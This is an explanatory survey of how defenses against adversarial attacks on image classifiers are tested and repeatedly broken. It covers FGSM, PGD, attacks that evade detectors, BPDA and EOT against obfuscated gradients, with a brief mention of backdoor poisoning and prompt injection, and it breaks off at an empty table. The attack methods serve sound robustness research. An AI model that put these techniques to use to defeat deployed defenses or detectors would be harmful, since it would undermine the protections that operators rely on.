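# How defenses against attacks on machine learning are tested, and what shared testbeds add

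## What it means to test a defense

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples. An image classifier, for instance, adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until it correctly labels a large collection of pictures, and it is then used to label new ones. An attacker who wants it to fail can tamper with the pictures it learns from or the ones it is given to label. Adversarial machine learning is the study of this tampering, and a defense is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to prevent such tampering from working. Researchers usually judge a model by counting its mistakes on a sample of test data. Most of the difficulty in testing defenses arises because this method is no longer reliable when an opponent chooses the data.

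### Adversarial examples and other attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The image classifier GoogLeNet then changed its label for the photograph to "gibbon", according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey that reprints the picture.

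To make the pattern, the three researchers computed for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the model's error. They then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that increased the error. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs very little computation because it takes a single step. A network of another type misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

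*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes this as evasion, in which the attacker changes the trained model's input but not the model itself. Evasion also works with physical objects. One group printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition miss the wearer or take them for someone else, and another put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. An adversarial patch is a printed or rendered pattern of this sort, placed in a scene to mislead a vision system. The attacker doesn't control individual pixels, and the pattern has to keep working as distance, angle, lighting and camera change. Attackers often handle this by optimizing the pattern over many simulated viewing conditions at once.

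Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. In 2008 researchers showed that an attacker could send a spam filter junk mail filled with words from ordinary correspondence, and that a filter trained on it would begin to block legitimate mail. Damage that broad tends to show up in routine accuracy figures, but a backdoor is harder to notice. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first of its kind, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training pictures and changes their labels to a chosen class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class, and later assigns any picture with the patch to it. The NIST taxonomy also covers theft of private data and, for language models, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The definitions below come from work on evasion of image classifiers, where the theory of testing is most exact.

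### Threat models

"This defense works" is hard to check until someone says against whom. A threat model supplies that: it states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defense itself. Without one, they argue, the claim of robustness tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially false. (An attacker with no limits at all could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon.)

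Testing a defense starts with defining what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a specific one. Sometimes one kind of mistake matters much more than another. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about harmless files flagged as malicious.

Tests usually set a budget for how much the attacker can change. If $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one, the rule is $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the distance between the two and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a small number. The most common distance in this work, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. If values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon = 8$, each value may change by up to 8. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't follow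 such a rule. Someone disguising malware, for example, can rewrite as much of the file as they like, provided it still runs. They defend the small budget because they think a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. That seems reasonable, though they report no experiment to support it. Passing the small-budget test, however, doesn't show that a model can withstand stickers or patches.

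Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model and its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with confidence scores and sometimes with just the label. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and might know the network's design but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should not assume an ignorant attacker. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defense may keep a secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system, but the method itself must be treated as public. White-box tests therefore include adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense. A defense that survives every white-box attack also survives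 black-box ones, but surviving black-box attacks does not guarantee that it will survive white-box ones.

Attackers must also stay within the threat model. If a defense is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure does not break the defense, though it may well reveal something about the model's limits.

### Robust accuracy and how to attack it

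Ordinary or "clean" accuracy is the share of untouched test pictures a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the worst change the threat model allows. For $n$ test pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a model $f$ and a set $S$ of allowed changes $\delta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right].$$

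The bracketed term is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. A picture's score is the minimum of this term over all changes, so one harmful change is enough to make the score 0.

Nobody can compute this by trying every permitted version of a picture. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. With a budget of 8, each number can take up to 17 values, so a single picture has roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions. An attack is a way of searching them for a bad one.

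The workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It repeats the FGSM step many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

- $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, and $x^t$ the altered picture after $t$ steps.
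- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed throughout.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from $y$. The attacker wants it large.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. It gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises if that value goes up.
- $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, so every value moves by the same amount.
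- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which brings the picture back inside the allowed set whenever a step has carried it out.

Take one pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, and suppose the gradient keeps pointing up. Four steps bring the value to 108. The fifth would make it 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the procedure amounts to descending on the negative of the loss.)

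Mądry and colleagues had some reason to hope that PGD finds the worst change. When they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist.

A gradient search can fail even when a model is easy to fool. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran an improved PGD attack against a published CIFAR-10 defense and found that the model was still 89.48% accurate. When they ran the same procedure with a different loss function, aimed at specific wrong labels, accuracy fell to zero. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss may become so small that the computer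 rounds it to zero. The search then has no direction to follow, even though many small changes to the image would still fool the model.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is easy to estimate. If a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 pictures it did not train on, its accuracy on similar pictures is about 90%, give or take two percentage points, and testing more pictures narrows the margin. Robust accuracy is harder to estimate because it must hold against every attacker the threat model allows. A test tries only a few attacks, and an untried attack may still cause the model to mislabel pictures it got right in the test, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

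Suppose two attacks, A and B, are run on those 1,000 pictures. "Flipped" counts pictures the model had right and now gets wrong.

| Attacks in the test | Flipped | Still right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| A | 300 | 600 | 60% |
| B | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| A and B | 650 | 250 | 25% |

Both attacks flip the same 150 pictures. A alone flips another 150 and B alone another 350, so together they flip 650. A researcher who ran only A would report a robust accuracy of 60%. One who ran both and reported only the stronger attack's result would give 40%, which is still too high, because a real opponent can use whichever attack works on each picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a picture as surviving only if every attack fails on it, which here gives 25%. A third attack might flip some of the remaining 250 pictures or none of them. Adding an attack can't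 reduce the number flipped, so the figure can only fall or stay the same. The true robust accuracy is somewhere between 0 and 25%, and the results in the table can't narrow that range.

The same thing happens with real models. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. As the attacker's effort increased, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Another defense, in Croce and Hein's set, had a clean accuracy of 79.28%, and four attacks scored separately left it with 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. Scored together, the attacks left 18.50%, lower than the strongest attack alone.

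All this favors the attacker, who needs only one change that works, while the defender has to rule out all of them. It also makes it easy for experimenters to fool themselves, because a bug in the attack, too few steps or a badly chosen step size all make the defense look better. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That can't be right, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat gray.

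Vassilev and colleagues add that the people who propose a defense should also try hard to break it, but this takes time and skill. Evaluations therefore end up less rigorous, and defenses look strong until someone else tries to break them. Weaker tests also give results that are easier to publish.

Kevin Eykholt, who worked on the road-sign stickers, and co-authors argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the standard has become lopsided. Reviewers expect a defense to be nearly perfect against an opponent with full access to the model, they say, but let papers that propose attacks be vague about how anyone would get that access. In practice, a model is part of a larger system protected by passwords, monitoring and limits on use. This is a good argument about which threat model to choose, but under any threat model, the attacks tried so far give only an upper bound on a defense's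 robustness.

### Testing and verification

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot argue that testing alone cannot guarantee security. A test that finds $n$ harmful inputs shows that at least $n$ exist. A security guarantee requires an upper limit on that number, which takes verification, an argument that covers a whole range of inputs at once. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Yet they also say that high accuracy against an attack from CleverHans, their shared library of reference attacks, shows conclusively that a defense is strong. This contradicts their own reasoning, because using a reference implementation rules out a botched attack as the explanation for a good score, but a different attack could still succeed.

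Random trials are also unlikely to find very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Because a deliberate attacker searches for the failure, Carlini and colleagues think attacks are worth running even where no enemy is expected.

Verifying a classifier typically means proving that its label stays the same for every point within a given distance of a particular picture. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. One of the models Croce and Hein attacked, a classifier of handwritten digits, had a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, so its robust accuracy on those test digits, at the distance tested, must lie between the two.

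Upper and lower bounds on robustness are rarely that close. Proofs take far more computation as networks grow, and they hold only for the images checked and the distance chosen, so they don't cover a newly written digit. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best defenses without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than certified defenses, which are designed to make a proof possible. That comparison uses an upper bound for defenses without proofs and a lower bound for certified ones, so some of the difference may come from how robustness was measured.

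## 2013 to 2018: defenses published, then broken

In 2013 two papers, one by Battista Biggio and colleagues and the other by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, described attacks that made neural networks misclassify pictures by changing them in ways a person would not notice. Researchers soon proposed defenses, which they usually tested by running one or two published attacks and reporting how often the attacks failed. This is a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks designed without knowledge of the defense, so it measures how well the defense works against an attacker who is unaware of it. In early 2019 Carlini and colleagues cited 17 papers that had found such evaluations to be wrong or incomplete.

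### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that looked unusually strong. It works on the last step of a classifier. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l/T}}.$$

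$T$ is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training picture. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, on these probabilities instead of the labels. The defender sets $T$ back to 1 when using the second network.

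The argument for this was that most attacks follow gradients, and raising $T$ shrinks every gradient if the scores stay fixed. Papernot and colleagues expected the low sensitivity to last after $T$ went back to 1, but they presented this as an intuition that needed more analysis. Their measurements seemed to support it. Distillation at $T = 100$ raised the number of CIFAR-10 test pictures with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000.

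The test of distillation used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount to try to turn each of 100 pictures into each of the nine wrong classes. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

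*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the tiny gradients to the size of the network's scores. Training at $T = 100$ divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. The average combined size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. When $T$ returns to 1, the scores are no longer divided. Suppose an ordinary network gives two classes scores of 10 and 5, so the losing class has a probability of about 0.7%. If both scores are multiplied by 100, that probability falls to about $10^{-217}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero, so the attack stalls.

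An attacker can repair the old attack almost trivially by dividing the scores by $T$ before computing the gradient. With that change and two smaller ones, the attack reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of digits against a distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner conceded that they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it leaves little reason to think distillation helped.

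A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced attacks that use the raw scores from the start. One of them looks for an altered picture $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the score for class $i$, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second term falls as the score for $t$ rises relative to the highest other score, until it exceeds that score by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The new attacks succeeded against distilled networks on every picture tested.

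Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment. The older attack's success still dropped quickly as the temperature rose. With the new attack, the size of the change needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). This is probably the most telling result of the episode, because it suggests that higher temperatures made the older attack less effective without making the network harder to attack. FGSM still failed on distilled networks even after the division by $T$, which they said they could not explain.

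An attacker could also succeed without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools another trained for the same task. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and others used the name "gradient masking" for defenses that only deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. They showed that examples computed on a substitute network could get past such defenses, including defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner also got past distillation by raising $\kappa$ in their attack on an ordinary network until the adversarial examples transferred to the distilled one.

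### Ten detectors

Labeling altered pictures correctly was difficult, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Three used a network trained to spot adversarial examples. Others looked for statistical traces in the pixels or in the classifier's inner layers, or checked whether the label stayed the same after the picture was blurred or the network was randomly changed. The original results were often excellent. One detector that used the inner layers caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks.

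Carlini and Wagner first ran their own stronger attack without adapting it to the detectors. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed. Against this attack, the inner-layer detector caught 81% of adversarial examples but also flagged 28% of unmodified images. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of that dataset's images are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tend to leave faint values there. This difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

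Next they assumed an attacker who knows the detector and its weights. This attacker has two goals, to fool the classifier and to get past the detector, but gradient descent needs a single quantity to work on. So they combined the two networks into one imaginary classifier $G$ with an extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for class } N+1. \end{cases}$$

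$Z_F$ holds the classifier's scores, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the picture. If the classifier's top score is 12, the extra class scores 18 and wins when $Z_D$ is 0.5, but scores 6 and loses when $Z_D$ is −0.5. Any attack that makes $G$ choose an ordinary class $t$ therefore produces a picture that the classifier labels $t$ and the detector lets through. Attacking $G$ worked every time against a separate detector network.

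For a detector based on kernel density, which measures how typical a picture's internal representation is of its supposed class, they added a penalty to the attack's objective instead:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\left(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\right).$$

They set $\epsilon$ so that the penalty is zero once the altered picture is at least as typical as the median training picture. They hardly needed the penalty on CIFAR-10, because in 80% of cases the adversarial example already looked more typical than the original.

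The detector that was hardest to evade used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It ran the classifier repeatedly with different parts off and flagged pictures whose answers varied. When attacked through $G$, it still caught 60% of the attempts. An evaluation that stopped there would have counted as adaptive but given the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack failed because the detector computed its measure of disagreement from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ balanced the objective. They then drew several fixed copies of the randomized network and attacked them all at once, which succeeded 98% of the time.

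They measured each detector's benefit by how much an attacker had to change a picture, using the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered version.

| Detector | Data | Distance without it | Distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
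| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

At the largest MNIST distances, people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to evade each detector stayed invisible to people, even for dropout, which required changes five times larger. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and considered randomization the most promising direction. They had to rebuild seven of the ten because no code was available, so some details may differ from the originals.

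Their first test, with the uninformed attacker, was easy to misread as a reason to study such attackers. Its purpose was only to show that some defenses failed even against this very weak attacker. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues reported that both researchers regretted not stating this purpose and discouraged others from citing the study in support of such tests.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 many inventors of defenses had learned to test with iterative attacks such as PGD, and they claimed robustness against a white-box attacker. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, was "teeming with defense methods" that year, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of the accepted papers and found that seven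 of the methods relied on leaving an attacker's program with a gradient that was missing, wrong or useless. The paper called this obfuscated gradients, a special case of gradient masking in which the defense's own design causes the masking.

For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a model rounds each one to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A value of 100 becomes 96, as does every value from 89 to 103. Changing the pixel slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, which is also zero, so it leaves the picture unchanged. The measured robust accuracy then equals the clean accuracy.

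But an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise that pixel to 106, which rounds to 112. The classifier then receives a change of 16, twice the budget. In this case the defense enlarges the attacker's change but makes it harder for the attacker to find.

This is a shattered gradient, one that does not exist or is incorrect because of a step without a usable slope or because of numerical trouble. The remedy of Athalye and colleagues is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the picture through the model, and a backward pass, which traces how the output depends on each pixel. BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass and replaces it with something smooth in the backward pass. If $g$ is the rounding step, $f$ the classifier behind it and $\hat{x}$ the current picture, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, and the attacker can pretend that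 $g$ does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

In the example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 96. If the gradient points up, steps of 2 move the pixel from 100 to 102, 104 and 106, and the rounded value jumps. The gradient is only approximate, so the attack may need more steps. If the attacker uses the smooth replacement in both passes, the attack works much worse or not at all, because it targets a different model. One of the nine ICLR papers included a defense that reduces the number of possible color values, which is a form of rounding, and BPDA with the same substitution defeated it.

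Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use chance. One ICLR defense resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw learns how to fool the model on that draw, and the next draw will be different. Its inventors had attacked a small set of fixed draws and dismissed anything larger as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which follows the average gradient over the random transformations $t$:

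$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right].$$

In practice, the attacker draws a few transformations at each step and averages their gradients. Ten draws were enough against another randomized defense. The resulting images fooled the resizing defense in all ten tries, so their success did not depend on a lucky draw.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long chain of computations, each feeding the next. The chain's gradient is a product with one factor per computation. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about $4 \times 10^{17}$, both useless for guiding an attack. Several defenses had such chains because they tried to "purify" a picture by replacing it step by step with a similar one that was likely under a generative model.

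An attacker can get around this problem by reparameterization, which means writing the picture as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only pictures that the purifier $g$ would leave unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$ and needs gradients only through $h$, a short computation. This would have worked perfectly against Defense-GAN, a purifier tested on MNIST, if Defense-GAN had left such pictures unchanged. In practice it altered them slightly, and the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and reduced accuracy to 55%.

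Defense-GAN was the partial success. They broke the other six completely, by their own count, each within the threat model of the original paper. For some of them the numbers before and after are directly comparable:

| Defense | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
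| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a purifier) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The allowed change was about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale in every row. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This shatters the gradient much as rounding does.

The count of seven out of nine can't be generalized to all defenses, because the three researchers left out two ICLR papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. One of the seven also described a detection method that its inventors said they had not meant as a defense. The count is still striking, since all nine papers had passed peer review with a claim of white-box robustness.

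Some of the original tests had contained clues. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% against a white-box attack and 67% against a black-box one. That can't reflect real robustness, since the white-box attack should have done at least as well. Athalye and colleagues listed this among five warning signs. The others are:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails sometimes;
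- random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

They cautioned that the list of five signs might not cover every case, but people used it as a pass-or-fail test anyway. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained about this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. A defense can show none of the signs and still score well because it hides its gradients.

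In the 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared this record with symmetric-key cryptography, where less than six years of work had led to AES, a cipher Carlini called "basically perfect" in the slides. Carlini said that after more than six years, machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. The real progress, in Carlini's view, was that people who tried hard now knew how to evaluate a defense correctly.

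### Why adversarial training held up

Two of the nine ICLR defenses did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and both trained the model on adversarial examples. The idea goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2014. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the defender looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

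The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch of pictures, the defender runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their correct labels.

The success of adversarial training depends heavily on which attack generates the training examples. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, explains how training against FGSM, a one-step attack, can fail. The training loss becomes small if the model has no harmful changes nearby, but also if the model's loss curves so sharply that a single straight step misses them. In their experiments, this training weakened one-step attacks on the model, which then produced pictures that even undefended models classified easily. Mądry and colleagues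 likewise found that, with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

PGD is less prone to this failure because it takes many small steps from a random starting point and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry and colleagues also found that white-box attacks lowered accuracy more than black-box attacks, as one would expect from a model with usable gradients. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and 64.2% under the strongest black-box one. On MNIST, the figures were 89.3% and 95.4%. Athalye and colleagues ran their own attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, with up to 10,000 steps where needed, but accuracy stayed at 47%, no lower than in the original tests. The other defense that survived, a variant called cascade adversarial training that requires less computation, kept only about 15% accuracy at half the perturbation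 budget. Its inventors had tested it with a strong attack and had not claimed higher accuracy.

In 2017 adversarial training looked like the beginning of a solution. Mądry and colleagues wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach", published their models and invited others to attack them. Seven years later Eykholt and colleagues still described adversarial training as the simplest method that measurably improves a model's accuracy under attack.

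Its protection is narrow, though, and applies to the kind and size of change used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the trained budget. Mądry and colleagues did find that their MNIST network resisted some changes measured by a different distance, but later work was less favorable. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that the method mainly protects against certain types of attack used during training.

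Even when attacks stayed within the perturbation limit used in training, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the pictures. Its clean accuracy was also about eight percentage points below the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training. The method also needs large networks, since small ones trained against PGD sometimes assigned every picture to the same class. It takes a lot of computation because every training update first requires a full attack, with seven gradient steps for CIFAR-10 and forty for MNIST. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was still difficult at the scale of ImageNet.

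## 2019 to 2022: rules for attacking one's own defense

In February 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues published guidelines for testing defenses. Carlini had helped break defensive distillation, which Papernot, another member of the group, had helped invent. The group asked defenders to state a precise threat model, attack their own defense adaptively, and check that the attacks work.

### Adaptive attacks and sanity checks

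After choosing a threat model, defenders should look for any attack that might succeed within it. Running published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other people tuned those attacks to other defenses. The attack has to run against the complete defense, including any step that transforms the picture first, and its loss function has to suit that defense. Carlini and colleagues also warned against testing with several nearly identical attacks. For instance, the basic iterative method differs from PGD mainly in that PGD starts from a random point near the original picture, so a defense that stops one will usually stop the other.

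The guidelines also include sanity checks, several of which turn the warning signs from the ICLR 2018 study into routine experiments. Most of them look for results that would be impossible if the attack worked properly:

- **An attack with no limit on the size of the change must always succeed.** The attacker could simply swap the picture for one of another class, so any failure means that something is wrong with the attack.
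- **A larger budget must help the attacker.** It includes every change that a smaller budget allows. With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.
- **Doubling the number of steps should not produce more successes.** If it does, the attack stopped too early. Few real attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
- **White-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box ones.** A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack. Defenders should compare the attacks picture by picture, since averages can hide exceptions.
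- **Random noise should not beat a gradient attack.** Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per picture.
- **An attack on a randomized defense should succeed once the random choice is fixed.** If it still fails, randomness is not what stopped it.

The guidelines also ask defenders to release their code and trained models. For the ICLR 2018 study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

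Carlini and colleagues called their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient." They expected some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and noted that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, did not meet them all. They told readers not to follow the list mechanically.

### Thirteen more broken defenses

A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and reported on all of them. They estimated that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Carlini noted in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that only three of the thirteen papers had not tried an adaptive attack.

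Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defenses and cut accuracy well below the published figures. They sent their results to the inventors, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed them.

One of the simplest cases was Ensemble Diversity, which averages the answers of several networks. Its inventors trained the networks to disagree about the wrong classes, hoping that a change that fooled one network would be less likely to fool the others. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. They tested the defense with many attacks, but three of these were closely related and ran for only 10 steps. The ensemble's 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02 looked suspicious because it was higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model.

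Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the attacks had stopped too early. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and more steps made no further difference. Running the attack three times from different random starting points lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and works back toward the original. A few repetitions of this attack reduced accuracy to zero. Doubling the number of steps, as the 2019 checklist recommends, would have exposed the problem.

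The Odds are Odd, a detector, had a subtler flaw. Its inventors assumed that adversarial examples are fragile, so that adding random noise $\delta$ changes the network's scores more than it would for an ordinary picture. Let $m_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over another class $i$, meaning the difference between their scores. The detector computes how much of this lead the noise removes on average,

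$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[m_i(x+\delta)\right],$$

and rejects the picture if the result is too high for any $i$. The first term is large when the network is very confident without noise. The second is small or negative when noise often changes the label. Either can push the result over the limit.

The original tests included PGD combined with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the standard way to handle randomness, and the inventors claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. But PGD pushes the network's confidence in the wrong class as high as it can, which makes the first term abnormally large, and EOT improves only the second term. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change have the opposite problem, because they stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise flips the label.

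Tramèr and colleagues wanted an adversarial example with ordinary confidence. They took an unaltered picture $x_t$ from another class and turned $x$ into a picture $x'$ whose scores $z(x')$ matched those of $x_t$, by minimizing

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

Attacks using a new objective fooled the classifier every time, and a version of the detector that used one kind of noise caught only 17% of them. When EOT was applied to this objective, that detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary pictures. The detector's inventors had also used EOT, which is the right method for handling randomness, but their objective made the attacks detectable.

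Four of the other cases show how varied the mistakes were. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8.

| Defense | Flaw in the original attack | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
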